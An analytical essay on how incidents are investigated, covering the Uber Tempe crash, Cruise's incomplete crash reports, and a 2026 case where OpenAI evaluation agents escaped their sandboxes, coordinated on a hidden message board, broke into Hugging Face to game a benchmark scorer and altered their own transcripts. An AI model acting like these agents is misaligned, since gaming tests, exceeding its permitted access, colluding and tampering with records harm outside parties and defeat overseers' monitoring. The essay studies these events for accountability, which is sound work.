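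The forward-facing video was the most misleading record. In it, the woman emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. Tempe police released the footage within days, and it made the crash look almost unavoidable. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much more than the camera had recorded. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen her. The NTSB estimated more cautiously that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

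### From the operator to the company's management

The Board's official "probable cause" is that the operator was not watching the road because she was distracted by her phone. The Board also asked why a trained employee had stopped watching and why nobody had noticed. Without those questions, the lesson would have been to hire a more careful operator.

The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, a problem that researchers call *automation complacency*. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip, and she spent 34% of that time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second employee to note unusual events. Uber gave that task to the operator when it installed the tablets, which allowed it to put more cars on the road but removed someone who might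 have noticed the operator's phone or the pedestrian.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used the footage to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

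The company also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. Its training course had operators practise with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber therefore knew about the hazard, but its software assigned no goal to such a pedestrian. A driving log cannot support this finding, because it depends on comparing the software with the training programme.

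The Board listed three contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. The nearest federal equivalent to a system card was a *safety self-assessment*, a voluntary public report by the company. Uber published one in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. The Board recommended making these reports compulsory and having the road safety regulator evaluate them.

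Ranking the operator first is debatable, because the removal of the second employee and the disabling of the Volvo's brakes could both reasonably be called root causes. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and called Uber's removal of the second employee complacency too.

### Cruise's second movement

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody at the wheel. It hit her and stopped, then moved forward again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

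The first impact may have left the Cruise car little time to react, but its second movement was a separate failure. According to Fortune (2024), the car had classified the crash as a side collision and begun to pull over. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side collision but very dangerous when a person is under the car.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together, these three errors led the car to keep going instead of making an emergency stop. As in Tempe, the log made a second-by-second account possible, but evidence about what people did or saw was harder to recover. Fortune reports that the inquiry could not establish exactly what Cruise's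 remote assistance staff had seen that evening.

### What Cruise told people

Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with officials. It filed the firm's report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of two state agencies that license driverless taxis, along with the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials.

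| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| Press | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman; nothing about the dragging |
| DMV, mayor's office and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | Meetings on 3 October in which Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video; staff did not mention the dragging |
| NHTSA, a few hours after its meeting | A copy of the full video |
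| CPUC | An offer to show the full video, which Cruise employees say the agency declined |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video and a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA, in writing | A crash report that left out the dragging |

The full video lasted 45 seconds and had nine panes. Cruise planned to let the "video speak for itself" and to answer questions about the dragging if anyone asked. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Even with a good connection, someone watching nine panes for the first time could easily have missed the second movement. Cruise already knew about the dragging, and showing officials the video was a poor substitute for explaining what had happened.

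Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the crash. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. A forensic search of Cruise's systems did not show which version the DMV had seen. Investigators could reconstruct the crash from data, but to reconstruct Cruise's meeting with the DMV, they had to rely mainly on messages and employees' memories.

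The law firm Quinn Emanuel had good access to Cruise, reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its findings embarrassed Cruise, its client. But it did not interview the officials who said that Cruise had misled them. GM was also a client, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Quinn Emanuel also excluded Cruise's safety processes from its review, while Exponent's task was to find the technical cause. The Board had examined how Uber managed safety, but neither firm was asked to do the same at Cruise.

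Publishing a report does not guarantee that people will learn what is in it. The programmer Dan Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and then skimmed the report itself. He concluded that the writers of four of the stories had probably not read it.

### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported that Cruise later paid the CPUC $112,500 in a settlement.

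The federal penalties against Cruise were for its written reports. In September 2024, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, according to the Verge story *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The consent order that settled the case also required a plan for complying with the reporting rules, CarPro noted.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise paid $500,000 under a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company keeps to certain terms. The agreement was for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Its terms included cooperation with government inquiries,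 annual reports to prosecutors and a safety compliance programme (RetailWire, *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report*, 2024).

The three fines come to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of GM. Losing the permits did far more damage. The prosecution is still important because giving NHTSA the full video within hours did not excuse Cruise for writing a false account of it.

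### The Standing General Order on crash reports

Cruise had to send NHTSA those reports under the Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in 2021. The order requires named companies, currently 106, to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed but need a driver's constant attention. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

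The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025.

| Type of crash | Automated driving | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployed, or pedestrian or cyclist hit | Yes | Yes | 5 calendar days after the company learns of it |
| Vehicle towed away | Yes | No | 5 calendar days |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |
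| Important new facts about a crash already reported within 5 days | Yes | Yes | 15th of the next month |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The form covers the vehicle, the software version, the road and the crash scene, what the car hit, the damage and the worst injury. It also records whether the system was on, what data exist and whether the car was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself. A narrative describes what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA offers the reports for download on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

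Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its design domain, and the narrative. These are some of the most useful items to an outsider trying to learn why a crash happened. In the narrative, companies must bracket the particular words they want withheld, and the agency decides whether the claim is justified. In a case like Cruise's, the car's second movement would belong in the narrative, so a company could ask to hide it from the public even if it reported it honestly to the agency. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

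The 2025 amendment gave companies more time to report crashes and required less information. In 2023, Cruise had to file one-day, ten-day and thirty-day reports. A company now has five days to report a severe crash and must update its report only if it learns something new. NHTSA also dropped some fields, most duplicate reports and the requirement to file a monthly report when there is nothing to report. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, said the changes significantly eased some of the obligations. The longer deadline may help a company check its first account, but it also allows more time for evidence to be lost before the agency learns of a crash.

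In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to continue collecting the reports for another three years and received 14 comments. Its reply in May, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), kept the order unchanged. The agency refused to make companies report near misses or miles driven, or to require independent checks of what they say. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and said it could ask for more information in a follow-up investigation. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

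That is a fair defence of a short form. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and estimates that each initial report takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. Nobody could investigate every minor crash as thoroughly as the one in Tempe. But an early-warning system depends on first reports being accurate enough to show which crashes deserve attention.

Crash reporting also depends on the company knowing about the crash. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars, but not for crash reporting. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covers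 information from any source, but a company that never looks for crashes may still have no information to report.

### The air-accident model

The Board investigated the Tempe crash using a method from aviation, where investigators try to prevent the next accident and leave it to others to assign blame. Under the Board's rules, an investigation has "no adverse parties" and does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

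Aircraft of a certain size must carry recorders that can survive a crash, and American law protects the most sensitive recordings. The Board may not publish cockpit audio, but it releases a transcript of the relevant parts. In a lawsuit, a judge can allow access to the recording if a fair trial requires it. Similar limits apply to voice and video recordings from road vehicles when the Board holds them. These limits do not bind the police, which is how the public came to see the Uber operator's face in the moments before the crash.

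Uber kept its driving log because it used the log for development, not because of any such tradition. In 2018 federal law set no standards for automated driving systems, and data recording was only one of the subjects in NHTSA's voluntary guidance. The Volvo's standard modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the module that would have recorded the car's emergency braking had nothing to record because that system was off.

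The Board also invites companies and agencies with relevant expertise to join an investigation as *parties*. Parties supply engineers and data but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. An outsider would have struggled to interpret Uber's log without Uber's engineers, just as the physicist in Tyler needed the operator's help to reproduce the Therac-25 fault.

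Finally, nobody may use the report that gives the Board's conclusions as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The rule doesn't cover factual reports by the Board's investigators, such as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page document on the technology in Uber's car. The company's own records also remain available to a court in the usual way. A family can still prove its case from the facts, but it has to find its own expert to say what caused the death.

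### Does protection buy candour?

The argument for these protections is that a company's employees know things nobody else can find out quickly, but their lawyers would tell them to say as little as possible if every admission could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Reducing that risk should therefore produce better information and earlier repairs. Proposals for safe harbours for AI developers use the same reasoning.

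Uber's conduct fits the argument that protection encourages openness. It gave NTSB investigators the complete data for the trip, and admitted that its spot checks on operators were infrequent and that it could not document how often they happened. It also changed its software, staffing and management before the report came out. But this does not prove that protection caused the openness, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas and Uber needed to regain the trust of the public and the states before it could resume testing.

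Cruise's behaviour is weak evidence for the opposite case. The agencies it dealt with could fine it or suspend its permits, so it had more to fear from an admission. Yet Quinn Emanuel emphasised the company's preoccupation with the press, and Cruise voluntarily told the city's police and fire departments about the dragging on the same day that it failed to mention it to NHTSA. A rule against using reports in civil suits would probably not have changed this behaviour.

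Critics object that companies help establish the facts while victims' families cannot be parties, and that a court may never hear the most authoritative account of the cause. A company might also steer investigators towards a convenient explanation, particularly when only its own engineers can read the log. In Tempe, however, the Board blamed two of the parties to its investigation, Uber and the Arizona transport department. It also had some independent checks. Data from the Volvo's modules matched Uber's log of how the car had moved, and the police and the streaming companies supplied the phone evidence.

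A more serious complaint is that the consequences of the crash were unequal. Uber settled with the woman's family within two weeks, and in March 2019 prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. They charged only the operator, the employee with the least power over the design of the test. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The rule on civil suits did not cause this outcome, because the family settled long before the report existed and the rule does not apply to criminal cases. But the case shows that a company can face few legal consequences even when its failings are thoroughly explained.

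The law can keep an honest investigation's conclusions out of a damages suit and still make it a crime to give investigators a false record. Cruise's prosecution followed that principle, since the company was charged for what it wrote about the crash rather than for the crash itself.

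## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: an outside investigation inside OpenAI

Unlike the NTSB, which had the legal power to demand Uber's records after the crash in Tempe, the outsiders who investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could not compel the company to hand over records. They worked inside OpenAI by agreement, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. They still saw far more than the public had, and they tested how complete their evidence was.

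OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to reach the open internet or communicate with one another, but from 8 July they did both. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to do this; they were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

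### What each account added

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents ran on.

Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.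 Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It said that the models had been trying to get the solutions to their test, but did not say how many agents had taken part. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI updated the notice on 28 July to explain that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and to disclose that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

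Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, was much fuller. Fortune (2026) contrasted its 23 pages with the seven bullet points in OpenAI's update. Schneier (2026) reproduces the report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face reconstructed by matching its own logs with logs it had recovered from an outside machine the agents were using. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Throughout the summary, it calls the intruder "the agent", in the singular.

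The outside investigators reported the number of agents a month later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. This changes what a developer has to fix, because hundreds of agents that pass on their discoveries and assign each other work are a different problem from a single agent that won't give up.

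Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described an attempt to steal test answers. Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to work out the answer, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all of this without improving their scores. Hugging Face could not have discovered the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer from its server logs, because they expressed it in their reasoning and in messages to each other.

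The most useful part of OpenAI's technical report, also published on 26 August, covers what the company knew before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

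The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary OpenAI published alongside it says they "should have." In the second wording, OpenAI admits a failure. An investigator would want the alerts, messages and shift notes from those weeks to find out whose failure it was.

Outsiders have continued to add details without OpenAI's help. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by a group of independent researchers, came out on 25 September and used only public evidence. It reports, for example, that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched the company's Slack messages for information about their evaluation. Readers can download a redacted dataset and check at least some of the researchers' work, which they cannot do with the transcripts inside OpenAI.

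### A model with no release and no system card

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers usually write a system card when they release a model, and the main model had not been released. GPT-5.6 Sol had been, but its agents in the attack ran without the classifiers and other safeguards of the commercial product. Readers could therefore learn little from a system card for that product about how well OpenAI had contained this test.

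Most of what the public knows about the main model comes from accounts of the incident. The technical report describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and used by a small number of staff for research. Wijk and colleagues add that it was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with almost any request, and that nobody had built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI removed some further context about the model's training and use from Wijk and colleagues' report, citing intellectual property.

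OpenAI's summary calls the model "Internal Model 1", while the outside report calls it "HPIM", short for "highly-persistent internal model". Readers have to infer from the model's role in each document that the two names refer to the same model.

A second unreleased model appears only in the technical report. In July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The report doesn't contradict this, but it discloses that on 19 July agents running on a relative of OpenAI's next model, Astra, regained control of the internal server and then gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI stresses that the relative had different *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Someone who read only the July statement could easily have concluded that the Astra family was not involved in any part of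 the incident.

### Seven questions and three visits

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was contracting with METR. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July:

1. Which models were involved, and were they already in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
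4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate agents collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI reasonably asked for the last question to be added, and the answer was yes. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

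The seven questions cover what the agents did, which models they ran on and part of why they behaved as they did, but not why the safeguards failed or what OpenAI had known. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs, so the outside investigators did not check the company's account of its response in June and July.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The original plan was one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They spent six days on its premises and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

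| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Little with confidence; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote to whom, and how the large joint projects developed |

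The investigators also had a copy of the message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files. Once the investigators had put the fragments together, they had more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws the agents had exploited there. A search like this depends on what investigators already know, so it tends to find the agents that broke in and miss those whose earlier work led to the attack.

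For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and searched for every ExploitGym transcript between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the first set, and together the two sets came to about 1,300. An outsider can judge this rule without knowing anything about the attack, because it depends on whether a transcript mentions the board rather than on what somebody thought was suspicious.

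With the wider set, the investigators could match messages with the agents that had written and read them. The messages are full of abbreviations and hard to understand alone. "PHASEONE", for instance, was an agent's name, but on the earlier visits the investigators had taken it for a stage in a joint project. The agent was one of the main organisers, and the investigators estimated that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

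With this context, the investigators could see that the attack was a late stage in a longer effort. For about two days before it, most activity on the board had been about fooling the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others. By the afternoon of 11 July, the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the traffic. A report based on the first set would probably have described a break-in with some coordination behind it, and would have explained much less about where that coordination came from.

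### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators discovered how much was missing from the first set during their second visit, when they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents that had written them for only three of those.

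Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, and a more careful search by OpenAI found six of the authors. OpenAI then repeated the search with a sample of 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of those and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, since the search would have missed some. By that estimate, the investigators had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI reported this on 12 August and, in the same message, invited the investigators back to see a larger set.

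They repeated the check on the final set with 100 new messages, all from 7 to 13 July. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact point where each message was written.

- For 93 messages, it found both the author and the action.
- For six, it found the likely author but not the action. In some cases the transcript ended too early, and in others a restart of the sandbox had erased part of it.
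- For one, it found no author.

(A more detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, perhaps because one message, posted by an automatic script, fits two categories.)

Wijk and colleagues use these results to judge whether agents are missing from their collection and whether the transcripts of the agents they do have are complete. The check found an author for 99 of 100 messages, so they conclude that the agents in the collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because 93 messages led to a recorded action, they estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity.

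With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share reaches down to about 94.5% for 99 successes, and runs from about 86% to 97% for 93 successes. "Well over 95%" is therefore slightly more confident than the sample alone justifies. The second estimate has other support, because the investigators calculated separately that restarts had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after finding the board, which fits the result.

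The check also can't detect an agent that only read messages or one that communicated somewhere else, because it starts from the messages on one board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal server. The agents also exchanged some files on outside services, although the investigators' searches suggest that this was a small minority of the traffic.

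### What was missing

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the time. For example, if an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with ten equal steps in between, the method would place the fifth step at 10:05.

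To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where prediction is easy. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times as a check, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are good enough for a day-by-day account of the attack, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

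The investigators could not query the main model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out a replay, which might have shown, for instance, whether the model would have attacked without encouragement from other agents.

After the incident, OpenAI ran a related experiment that measured how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT. This suggests that the missing safeguards were a root cause. But OpenAI's summary does not name the model tested, and the outside investigators did not examine the result.

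OpenAI also calculated that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was using such monitors elsewhere but not on these tests. OpenAI had since improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the calculation may overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time. Even so, the decision to leave the tests unmonitored is one of the clearest management causes of the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed it itself.

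The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI explained that a model had first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates make sense for a history of the break-in, but the period left out the first message boards in May, the weeks when the habit of exchanging messages developed, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself.

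The agreement also did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so the only evidence comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. Training then rewarded this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often as the run went on. OpenAI suspects that agents trained to work in teams had carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would mean training a comparable model without the suspect episodes, which OpenAI has not reported doing.

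### Altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests that were easy to recognise. The figure is probably too low, because their search missed some cases they later found by other means.

Investigators usually treat an event log as impartial evidence. The operator in Tempe could not rewrite the record on the car's tablet, even if she misremembered what she had been doing. A log is less reliable when an AI agent can tamper with its own records. The outside investigators saw no sign of large-scale alteration, and they thought moderate attempts would have shown up before any large-scale ones. They acknowledge that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

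The investigators found no evidence that the agents had manipulated their written reasoning, which is one reason to keep that reasoning alongside the record of actions. Agents often described in their reasoning what they were about to do to the record. But a future agent might not be so open, so a second log that the agent can't reach is better protection. Hugging Face's server logs were such a record for the attack itself, but the agreement did not include systematically comparing them with OpenAI's transcripts.

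OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the agreed period ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents did so, since they had little reason to. But the transcripts that might have settled the question were from the week after the agreed period, which was excluded from the investigation.

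### Using an AI model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). Three people could not have read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. They did not have time to read much of the analysis for several of the twelve searches.

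The AI readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators' search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. None of those agents alerted anyone. People can easily check ten cases by hand but cannot check thousands that way, so the larger totals in the report, including the 700 attackers, depend more heavily on the AI's judgement.

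Errors of tone are harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

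GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they did not notice it lying in its analysis, but are not confident that they would have. An obvious precaution would be to give a sample of the same transcripts to another company's model and compare the two models' answers. OpenAI would have had to either let some very sensitive records leave its control or run a competitor's model on its own machines.

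Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face said this let it do in hours what would usually have taken days. Safeguards also blocked the METR and Redwood investigators until OpenAI switched off the relevant ones for them. An investigator without the developer's cooperation would have to plan for such blocks in advance.

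Despite these faults, using AI to read the evidence was probably better than having three people read a small sample. That would have avoided the AI's biases, but it might easily have missed the long joint projects, which become visible only when someone connects messages across hundreds of transcripts. The report's quotations from individual agents are firmer evidence than its findings on timing and participation, which are best treated as estimates.

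### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR listed what an investigation of this kind needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list.

| Access on METR's list | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol; no access to the main model |
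| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreement |
| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreement |

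The investigators received most of what they needed to establish what happened, but very little that would explain how the behaviour arose. They could show that agents went along with the attack because their tasks were impossible and others were already taking part. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts why training had produced a model that found this argument convincing.

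METR had also wanted to know whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement covered neither question. Both matter more to the public than the exact order of events on 11 July, because the answers could help predict what might happen next.

### Were the terms too narrow?

The terms METR lists are easy to criticize. OpenAI set the period and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

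The most consequential gap is that no independent person has examined why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why what one team had seen in May did not reach the people in charge of the response in July. The NTSB treated questions like these as central to the Uber crash. The outside report did not address them because its terms did not cover decision-making or safety culture. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was greatly impressed by that report but disappointed by OpenAI's, which he found lacking in self-reflection on both subjects. OpenAI says its internal review of its processes is still under way.

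The investigators had a reason to accept less access, because if they had insisted on seeing training data, they might have started much later or not at all. METR had already said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators' report appeared six weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way when they visited.

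METR's reply is mainly about precedent. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for bringing in outsiders early and answering their questions openly, and they hope other developers will do the same. They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next serious incident. They write that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different without that worry.

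The history of the visits gives METR's argument some support. OpenAI helped to show that its first selection of transcripts was inadequate, then supplied a much better one, which made its agents' conduct look more organised. But OpenAI did this by choice, and when the investigators proposed a broader collection on 3 August, it had preferred to continue with the existing one as long as the report described its limits. If it had kept to that decision after the second visit, the published findings would have been based on about 30% of the agents' messages about the attack.

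## Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test: two investigations of one incident

The external investigators of OpenAI's agents relied on the company to select transcripts, and they could not run the main model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had more access when agents attacked outsiders during one of its own tests in July 2026. It had the transcripts of every run, and it could still run Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of the misconduct. But it did not have Anthropic's records of the model's training.

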